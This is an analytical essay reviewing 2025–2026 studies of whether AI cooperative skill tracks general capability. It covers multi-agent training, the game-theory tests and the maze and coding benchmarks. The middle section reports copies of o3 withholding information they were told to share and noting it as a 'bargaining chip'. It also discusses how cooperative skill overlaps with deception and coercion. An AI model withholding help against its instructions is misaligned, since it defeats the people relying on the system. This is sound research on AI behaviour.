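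This reply is the best argument for step 3. To predict the next line of a quarrel or a business letter, a model probably has to represent something of what each writer knows and wants. The same body of text contains chemistry and case law, so a model that learns to predict all of it should improve at social and non-social problems together. It may also learn any connections between the two that human writing contains, and so inherit the results of human evolution through text.

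But text records what millions of people wrote rather than how any one mind works. A model can learn diplomacy mostly from diplomats and chemistry mostly from chemists, even if every diplomat is also good at chemistry. And the inheritance comes from the first stage of training. Developers then train models further with rewards they choose, which could strengthen one ability much more than another.

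In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained teams of four copies of a small language model that could message one another. The copies learned to coordinate when they all received the same reward for the team's success. When each was rewarded only for its own success, they faced a social dilemma that undermined cooperation. The starting model and messaging tools were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the reward.

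### Does general capability bring cooperative skill?

People who call cooperative skill and general capability inseparable may mean that capable systems will be good at cooperating without special training, that training in cooperation makes systems better at everything, or that nobody can teach cooperation without also teaching deception and coercion. Any of these could be true without the others.

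General capability should help with cooperation in some ways. An agent that can predict how others will respond is more likely to find an agreement. Dafoe and colleagues note that many groups learn to cooperate by trial and error, while agents that can reason about strategies might identify arrangements nobody has tried.

Evans and colleagues report that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, simulate arguments between several points of view, and that prompting for more of this conversation improves their accuracy. Models rewarded only for correct answers also became more conversational. This suggests that getting better at hard problems can lead to behavior that looks social. But the voices inside one model share all their information and have no conflicting interests, so simulating them doesn't require building trust, keeping promises or bargaining.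 A model could therefore get better at this kind of reasoning and still be poor at reaching a deal with a stranger.

More reasoning can also destroy cooperation. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, and let two players meet exactly ten times.

1. In round ten there is no future to protect, so each player does better by defecting.
2. Both know this, so nothing they do in round nine can affect round ten. Each therefore defects in round nine too.
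3. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to round one.

Two perfect reasoners end up with 20 points each, a third of what two tit-for-tat players get. Dafoe and colleagues explain that the reasoning only reaches the first round if each player knows how long the game is, knows that the other knows it, and so on for at least as many levels as there are rounds. Players who can't follow the chain that far may still cooperate for part of the game. They also cite experiments in which people contributed more to a common fund when they had to decide quickly.

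In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), seven AI agents repeatedly decide whether to try to use a system with limited capacity, and more sophisticated agents can leave the group worse off.

The perfect reasoners in the example defect because each is trying to maximise its own score, so none of this shows that capability reduces cooperative skill. If their goal were the joint outcome, they could look for a way to bind themselves to it, and better reasoning would help them find one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* makes the same distinction between what a system can do and what it tends to do. The example shows that capable agents won't necessarily cooperate, but leaves open whether they could if they tried.

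Driving is a better example of missing skill. According to Dafoe and colleagues, self-driving cars that coped well with other autonomous vehicles have struggled with assertive human drivers, who may inch forward at junctions, for example. But those cars were far from generally capable, so the example doesn't show whether a generally capable system could lack the same skill.

### Does training in cooperation raise general capability?

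If social interaction provides an endless supply of new problems, training agents together could make them better at much more than dealing with one another. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and their colleagues hope for this, but it would worry somebody who wants AI to become more cooperative without speeding up AI progress.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues acknowledge that this hasn't happened yet. They want agents whose innovations build on earlier ones indefinitely, but they say current algorithms for training agents together fail at this because learning settles into a fixed state or a cycle. They also say existing methods for teaching agents to cooperate tend to be brittle and to work poorly in new situations. They think each method they review has had only partial success, and that a system combining all of them would be more likely to work. Many of their successful examples also involve competition,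 such as systems that learn strategy games by playing against themselves, so it would be hard to tell how much cooperation contributed.

In newer work by Jha and colleagues, agents trained in teams of four then worked in teams of eight, and solved over 25 times as many coordination problems as the strongest alternative with a matched budget. Larger teams need more reliable communication. In one task, each agent holds a private number, and the team must list all the numbers in order. If each of the other agents' numbers reaches a given agent correctly 90% of the time, that agent has the complete list with probability 0.9³, or 73%, in a team of four, but only 0.9¹⁵, or 21%, in a team of sixteen.

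In the other task, agents search a branching set of rooms for an exit, and any of them can succeed alone. If each has a 10% chance, at least one agent succeeds 34% of the time in a group of four and 81% of the time in a group of sixteen, even if they never communicate. A group can look more intelligent merely because it is larger, which makes claims about the power of AI societies hard to assess. Jha and colleagues therefore compared their teams with the same number of agents working alone. Agents that communicated repeated nearly 50% less work and beat the independent searchers by up to 9.4 percentage points.

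Teams made these gains on the kinds of problem they had trained for. A model that learns to wait for every message before answering becomes a better teammate but may be no better at algebra. To show that cooperative training raises general capability, researchers would have to test individual models on unrelated problems before and after the training, and compare them with models given the same amount of training on something else.

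Closer cooperation has also gone with simpler individuals, a pattern that Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe as recurring in evolution. The cells in a body can't survive alone, and some social insects have specialised castes with smaller brains. Similarly, they report that social mammals living in groups of closer relatives tend to share more of the care of their young, but form fewer coalitions, exchange fewer favours, and have smaller brains and neocortices. One explanation is that a clever member threatens the group because it can find ways to serve itself.

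These cases show that cooperation doesn't require intelligence, but they don't quite show the same for cooperative *skill*. Close relatives largely share interests, so they can cooperate well without working out whom to trust. For AI, the cases suggest that teams with a shared goal may do well with simple members. Cooperation is more demanding between agents whose interests only partly overlap, and Dafoe and colleagues want more research on that kind.

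### Cooperation without deception and coercion

The evolutionary hypotheses bear most directly on this last question. If primates use the same intelligence to ally with companions and to outmanoeuvre them, as the Machiavellian hypothesis implies, these skills may be hard to separate in machines too. Dafoe and colleagues give several reasons to think so, none of which depends on evolution.

Understanding others helps an agent find a deal they will like, but it also exposes their weaknesses. To communicate honestly with someone who has reason to be suspicious, an agent must learn what makes a message believable and how to spot a lie, and a liar needs the same knowledge. An agent that can make binding promises can also make credible threats.

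Their example of commitment is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Driver swerves | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| Driver goes straight | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

If one driver can prove that she will go straight, the other does best to swerve, and they avoid the crash that would leave both with 0. But her commitment is also a threat, which gets her 1.5 and leaves him with 0.5, when both could have had 1.

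Coercion can support cooperation, since people often keep agreements because they would be punished for breaking them. Competition between groups may also be the best training for cooperation, and Dafoe and colleagues think it plausibly played that role in the evolution of complex life and in human history. A team that learns to work together to beat another team will also learn how to defeat opponents.

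They also suggest skills that might favour cooperation. One is making commitments that take effect only if all parties agree, such as contracts. In Chicken, the driver who would be left with 0.5 could refuse to sign. This looks promising because the safeguard is part of the arrangement and doesn't depend on what the agents know. Reputation systems and trusted hardware that verifies what an agent has observed would work similarly.

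Their other suggestion, communication that binds nobody and doesn't lower the sender's payoff, is less convincing. They argue that it should favour cooperation because listeners can ignore a channel that isn't useful. But a channel can be useful overall and still carry many lies, much as deceivers persist among cooperators in McNally and Jackson's model.

Even if the skills can't be separated, Dafoe and colleagues propose that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill are beneficial overall. Gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both improve, while gains in cooperative skill add up. The gains must be widely shared because if an AI system becomes much better at persuading people and the people don't become better at resisting, the gains in coercive skill don't cancel out. Dafoe and colleagues also say that the argument works best for coercion that only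 transfers wealth, and less well for coercion that destroys things.

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022), Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin propose that the foundation, which funds research in this field, should concentrate on skills that reliably make everyone better off. They call this differential progress on cooperative intelligence and say that it requires rigorous measurement. The foundation still lists how far such progress is possible among the questions it wants researchers to study. *Cooperative AI*, a beginner's account of the field, accepts that the capabilities that serve cooperation also serve deception, manipulation and extortion, but argues that other developers are building them anyway. That is a reason to think that cooperation research adds little to the danger, but it doesn't make the skills any easier to separate.

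Complete separation may not even be desirable. An agent that had never learned how lying works would be easy to deceive, and so a poor partner in any deal where interests conflict. A more realistic aim is a system that can recognise lies and threats but reliably doesn't use them. That would separate the system's behaviour from its abilities, so it would depend on the system's inclinations staying as its developers intended.

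## Experiments on cooperative skill and general capability in language models

Humphrey predicted that a good test of social skill would also test high-level intelligence. He imagined testing an animal with a machine as its partner. Researchers now give similar tests to language models, which removes some of the difficulties biologists face. A model can take the same test hundreds of times, its partner can be an exact copy of itself, and researchers usually know its general ability from other tests. If the prediction holds for language models, those that do best on general tests should also do best on tests with partners.

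A low score with a partner doesn't necessarily show that a model lacks cooperative skill, because the model may not have tried to cooperate.

### Ten copies that can help one another for free

For *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), Yadav, Black and Sourbut built a simulated workplace where agents lose nothing by helping each other. Ten copies of one model hold 100 pieces of information between them. Each copy always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces, most of which other copies hold. On its turn, a copy can ask for pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks any number of times. It keeps any piece it sends, and a public directory lists which copies hold which pieces. Every copy is instructed to maximise the whole system's revenue and to cooperate.

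The best policy is for each copy to ask for everything it lacks, send everything others ask for, and submit a task as soon as it is complete. A copy that asks in one round can submit in the next, so ten copies with two tasks each can finish 20 tasks every two rounds, or 200 over the 20 rounds of the game. A program that followed this policy averaged 204.

None of the eight models matched the program. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of its total and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini reached 6%. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50%, while the more capable o3 reached only 17%. Yadav and colleagues measured general capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. These ratings had a correlation of 0.16 with performance in the workplace (p = 0.71), and Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability does not predict cooperation.

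Eight models can't support a conclusion that strong. The 95% interval for the correlation shows how little they settle.

1. Transform the correlation so that its errors are roughly normal: *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)). For *r* = 0.16, this gives 0.161.
2. The standard error of *z* is 1/√(*n* − 3). With eight models it is 1/√5 = 0.447.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives −0.715 to 1.038.
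4. Reverse the transformation to get the interval for the correlation: −0.61 to 0.78.

The result is compatible with capable models being either much worse or much better at this kind of teamwork. The interval includes all the correlations between primate abilities that Reader and colleagues calculated, which run from 0.51 to 0.74. Capability and teamwork could therefore be as closely linked in language models as tool use and social learning are in primates. With 100 models, a correlation of 0.16 would have an interval of −0.04 to 0.35, which would exclude all the primate correlations.

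The real uncertainty is probably even larger, because the calculation assumes the eight models are independent, but four come from OpenAI and two from Google. Models from one developer share data and training methods, much as related species share ancestors, so Felsenstein's warning about counting relatives as separate evidence applies here too. Arena ratings are also a questionable measure of general capability, since they record which answers people like.

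The difference between o3 and o3-mini is more reliable because it is far larger than the variation between runs. Over five runs each, o3-mini averaged 103 tasks and o3 averaged 34. A more capable model can therefore do much worse at a cooperative task, though this result doesn't show whether o3 was less able to cooperate.

### Telling inability from unwillingness

To find out, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the system requested every missing piece, so the copies mainly had to answer requests. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, so the copies only had to ask and submit. The table gives performance as a percentage of the program's total. The last column shows how often the copies' private notes contained phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage.

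| Model | Nothing automated | Asking automated | Answering automated | Notes about withholding or leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 0% |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 | 2.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 | 0.1% |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 0.3% |

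Gemini 2.5 Flash failed through inability. It answered requests well but made them badly, so its score nearly tripled when the system made the requests automatically. o3 showed the opposite pattern. Its score was close to perfect when the system guaranteed answers but did not improve when the system automated requests, so its copies were failing to help one another when asked. Their notes suggest a reason, as one copy wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip", although the game gave the copies nothing to bargain for.

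Yadav and colleagues then added a small bonus, worth a tenth of the value of a task, for each piece of information a copy shared. The number of tasks o3 completed rose from 34 to 100. A bonus can't teach a model how to send information, so o3 must already have known how. Its earlier score was low mostly because it wasn't inclined to share, so that score is weak evidence about whether cooperative skill comes with general capability.

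The evidence that o3-mini withholds help is weaker, although Yadav and colleagues put it in the same category. With nothing automated, its copies answered 95% of requests. When the system sent the requests automatically, they still answered 77%, but the share of tasks they submitted once they held every piece fell from 95% to 61%. Failing to submit a finished task is not a refusal to help, and the automatic requests, which arrived every round for every missing piece, may have distracted them from their own tasks. The copies' notes also almost never mentioned leverage.

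GPT-5-mini is hard to classify. The bonus raised its output by 75%, but spelling out the three steps of the best policy raised it by 99%. Those instructions could have supplied missing information about how to cooperate here, or changed the behaviour of a model that had this information but tended not to cooperate.

Across the eight models, scores in the two automated conditions are almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.17). If the condition with automated asking mostly measures willingness to help, and the other mostly measures competence, then the more willing models are not generally more competent. But eight models is a small sample, and the interval for this correlation is about as wide as the one above.

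### Why a cooperation rate is mostly about inclination

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 standard games from economics, about 52,000 matches in all. In games about cooperation, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, the share of cooperative choices ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The models were much more alike in games that reward strategic reasoning. In one of these, each player picks a number and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins, so a good player has to think about what the others will think.

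Affonso reports a 48-fold difference in cooperation between models, a ratio that is so large partly because the lowest rate is close to zero. In percentage points, the models span 70 points on cooperation, 36 on strategic depth and 23 on coordination. Cooperation still varies most, but its contrast with the other two measures is smaller in percentage points than in ratios.

A model's developer predicted its cooperation rate better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. Across successive generations of small models, OpenAI's rate fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 39% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% for GPT-5 Mini, while Google's rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 29% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. Both companies' models presumably became more capable over these generations, so greater capability doesn't consistently raise or lower the rate.

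This is not strong evidence that cooperation and capability are separable, because the rate doesn't measure skill. A player cooperates by picking one of two lettered options, and any model that can read the rules can pick either. Which option is better depends on the opponent and on what the player wants. In Affonso's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The table shows what four kinds of player earn over ten rounds against two of the fixed opponents he used.

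| Player | Against tit-for-tat | Against an opponent that always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 0 |
| Cooperates for nine rounds, then defects | 32 | 1 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| Always defects | 14 | 10 |

The player who always cooperates has a perfect cooperation rate but earns nothing from the defector. Tit-for-tat does well against both opponents, yet it cooperates with the defector in only one round out of ten. A model's average cooperation rate therefore depends on how many defectors it meets, and a higher rate does not mean better play.

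Gemini 3 Pro cooperated fairly often through the ninth round and never in the tenth and last, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. Against tit-for-tat, defecting only in the last round raises a player's own score from 30 to 32 but lowers the two players' total from 60 to 59. The best last move therefore depends on whether a player wants the highest score for itself or the highest total for both, so here too either model could be playing skilfully for its own goal. Affonso also notes that the Claude models may not be inclined to reason backwards from the last round.

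A better measure would give every model the same goal, such as maximising the joint total. If a model that usually defects cooperated well under that instruction, it would have the skill but not the inclination. Affonso planned versions of the games with different goals but did not run them at scale.

Some of his other measures come closer to measuring skill, because they track whether a model responds to its opponent's moves. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 5% of the time after its opponent defected, which is close to tit-for-tat. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 14% of the time after cooperation and 22% after defection. This pattern rewards opponents for defecting and helps neither player build an agreement, so it is more likely to be a failure of skill.

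Coordination games should also be closer to tests of skill, because both players gain by matching their choices and so have little reason not to. The models scored between 0.62 and 0.85 in Affonso's coordination category. But that category includes matching pennies, where one player wins exactly when the other loses, so the scores are weaker evidence of a shared basic level of cooperative skill than they would otherwise be.

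He also has the least data on his most capable models. They played each game only once against each fixed opponent and never played another model, while the smaller models played each game five times against each fixed opponent and also played one another. The gap he reports between Anthropic's small models (about 40%) and its large ones (about 70%) may therefore partly reflect different opponents. This problem doesn't affect the trends among the small OpenAI and Google models.

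### Good alone, worse in pairs

Tests where partners share a goal and have to solve a problem together are better measures of cooperative skill. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, gave 32 models small mazes to solve. A model working alone saw the whole maze. In pairs, two copies of the model each saw a map with about half the squares hidden and had to agree on every move, with no rules about how to communicate. The researchers also gave a single copy both half-maps, to separate the difficulty of combining two maps from the difficulty of working with a partner.

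Almost every model did worse in a pair than alone. In one example, a copy of xAI's Grok 3 gave positions as row and column, and its partner read them as column and row. The start (1, 1) and the goal (5, 5) are the same in either order, so the mistake wasn't immediately obvious.

Davidson and colleagues infer that collaboration is "a distinct axis of capability", but the drop in scores when models work in pairs doesn't establish that by itself. If working in pairs lowered every model's score by 30 points, the drop would show only that mazes are harder with a partner. The best solo models would still be the best partners, and a single ability could explain both rankings.

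The ranking of the models is more informative, but the evidence is mixed. Larger models and those that reason before answering tended to do better in pairs, as Humphrey's prediction implies, but Grok 3 and Kimi K2 did worse than the smaller Grok 3 Mini. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, seemed to damage collaboration especially. If so, a training method can lower cooperative skill more than it lowers the ability to solve the same problem alone.

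Solving a 6 × 6 maze is not a measure of general capability, however. Davidson and colleagues contrast OpenAI's o3 with GPT-4.1-mini, which can both solve the mazes alone but get very different results in pairs. Since o3 is much more capable in general, this comparison is consistent with a link between collaboration and general capability. About half the models were also nearly perfect on the full maze, so the solo test couldn't rank those models. Harder solo problems might have predicted the paired scores better.

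In its first message, o3 set out a complete system for naming squares, confirmed the starting position and asked for the missing information. GPT-4.1-mini's first message explained the symbols on its map but proposed no naming system. When a stronger model wrote the first few messages before a weaker one took over, the weaker model closed much of the gap. A large part of the skill therefore seems to be agreeing on terms early, which a model could perhaps learn without becoming more capable in general.

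Programming is a more realistic test. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) contains 652 tasks in which two agents add different features to the same software. The features are compatible, but they usually require changes to the same parts of the code. Each agent works on a separate copy and can message its partner at any time. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and test both features. Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent assigned both features.

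Adding agents lowered the success rate on 46 tasks that were apparently easier than average, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is inevitable if every added feature has to work. If each feature worked independently with the same probability, a 68.6% success rate with two would imply about 57% with three and 47% with four. The actual rates were 10 and 17 percentage points lower, so adding agents seems to have also made each agent's job harder.

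The agents spent up to 20% of their actions on messages, but messaging did not significantly raise their success rate. It did reduce conflicts between their edits, which occurred in 29% of cases when an agent sent a plan in its first turn and in 52% when none did. The agents were good at agreeing on which lines each would edit but often neglected to agree on what the code should do. One pair's edits fitted together perfectly, but the task still failed because the agents had never discussed which values their code should use.

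Khatua and colleagues read 50 of the failures closely. In 42%, an agent had heard its partner's plan and then worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in 26% communication broke down, for example because nobody answered a question. The researchers suspect that training contributes to these failures. Developers teach models to distrust claims they can't check, since users may try to mislead them, but an agent that can't see its partner's code has to take the partner's word. If that is right, part of the failure comes from trained suspicion, and the models' underlying ability to cooperate may be better than their scores.

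Khatua and colleagues conclude that coordination, rather than coding ability, is a central bottleneck, and they call for more work on social intelligence. The comparison with solo agents partly supports this conclusion, but a single agent sees all the work, while paired agents can't see each other's, and human programmers might struggle under the same restriction. The researchers say that people usually work better in teams, but they didn't test people on these tasks. The two weaker models had smaller gaps between solo and paired work, mainly because they did badly even alone, so a small gap is not a sign of cooperative skill.

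The models in these tests date from 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better. According to Jha and colleagues, tens of thousands of agents have since worked together on a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of a famous mathematical problem. But the agents' designers may have specified how they were organised, and agents can follow a good plan without being able to make one.

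Cooperative skill can also include knowing when to leave a partner alone. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, paired four models with a human partner in a maze task and varied whether the human had an advantage. The models that solved the mazes reliably on their own involved the human in about 80% of first decisions when the human's route was shorter, and almost never when there was nothing to gain. Cohere's Command R, the weakest solo performer, made no such distinction. This supports a link between cooperative skill and solo ability, though the study tested only four models. The task itself may also create the link, because a model that can't work out its own route can't tell whether the human's is better.

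### Training a team

Comparing existing models can't show whether cooperative skill rises without general capability, because models differ in so many ways. Training the same model in different ways is a better test. Jha and colleagues did this with two small models, of 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. They used the two tasks described earlier, listing every agent's private number and searching a branching set of rooms for an exit.

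The training repeats three steps.

1. Eight teams of four attempt the same problem. A team earns 1 point if any member succeeds, minus up to a quarter of a point for the amount of text its members generate.
2. The researchers compare each team's reward with the average of the eight.
3. The training method makes everything that members of an above-average team wrote more likely in future, including their messages, and everything from a below-average team less likely.

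An agent can therefore earn credit for sending a message that only its teammate uses. In one control, each agent earned a reward only for its own success. In another, the model learned by imitating its own successful teams. For the search task, Jha and colleagues also trained single agents with the same number of attempts and the same text limit, then let four of them search independently. The table shows how often teams of four succeeded on new problems before and after training.

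| Training | Listing numbers | Finding the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Shared team reward | 2% → 93% | 85% → 90% |
| Individual rewards | 2% → 13% | 85% → 91% |
| Imitating successful teams | 2% → 35% | not tested |
| Shared reward without messages | not tested | 70% → 70% |
| Single agents | not tested | 82% → 80% |

The number task gives the most direct evidence so far that training can raise cooperative skill by itself. The first two rows of the table differ only in the reward. Putting four numbers in order is easy once an agent has them, so nearly all the improvement had to come from exchanging them reliably. Shared rewards mostly solved the cooperative part of the problem, and the causes of failure changed accordingly. At first, 53% of the teams that failed included an agent that never sent a message. Later, only 13% did, and in 71% of the failures an agent had received every number but wrote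 one down wrongly.

Individual rewards didn't work on this task because sending a number helps only the other agents. Late in that training, silent agents gave the right answer 5.6% of the time and agents that sent messages 1.8%, even though silence made the team less likely to succeed. The silence that the reward reinforced looked more like forgetfulness than selfish strategy. The silent agents' written reasoning mentioned rewards or credit in only about 1% of turns, and in 47% of turns they planned to send their number. Often a teammate's message interrupted them before they sent anything, and after dealing with their inbox they never sent the number. Reading what models write may therefore be an unreliable way to tell skill from inclination.

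In the search task, individual rewards worked as well as shared ones, because an agent can use its teammates' reports to find the exit itself. Most of the teams' ability came from imitating scripted demonstrations for 50 rounds before the reward training, and teams trained without demonstrations solved only 14% of the problems. The 9.4-point advantage over independent agents mentioned earlier came from teams of four and was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the 7-point advantage for teams of six was. The advantage disappeared with 12 or 16 agents, because that many independent searchers nearly always find the exit.

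The teams may have learned something quite narrow in the number task. By the end, about 80% of them followed the same routine, in which each agent broadcasts its number once. Five message templates covered 95% of their messages. The routine still worked to some extent with 12 agents but largely failed with 16. It involved no bargaining or trust between agents with different interests. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two tasks, small models and one training run per condition.

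They measured solo ability too, but only in the search task. When a team-trained agent worked alone, it found the exit 8 percentage points less often than an agent trained alone. However, the solo-trained agent had spent the same amount of training practising solo search, and the two had started from different demonstrations. Team-trained agents also begin by announcing which branch they will search, which would waste part of a limited text allowance when they work alone. A more useful comparison would be with the same model working alone before its team training. The results also include no tests outside the two tasks, so they can't show whether general capability changed.

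Jha and colleagues describe Avalon-M1, a 120-billion-parameter model trained with a collective reward to run organisations of agents, in which one agent acts as chief executive and hires the others. Its developers didn't train a single agent on the same problems for comparison, but found that one agent given the same total amount of text to think with recovered about three fifths of the gain. Much of the apparent benefit of teamwork may therefore come from using more computation.

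Researchers have also trained models on games and then looked at their reasoning, but the example Jha and colleagues cite, *SPIRAL* (2026), uses competition. According to its title, self-play on zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, "incentivizes reasoning". If that effect is real, it would be a machine version of Humphrey's ratchet, but it would not show that learning to cooperate has the same effect. Comparing the two would require equal amounts of training on zero-sum games and on games with a shared goal, along with the before-and-after tests on unrelated problems described earlier.
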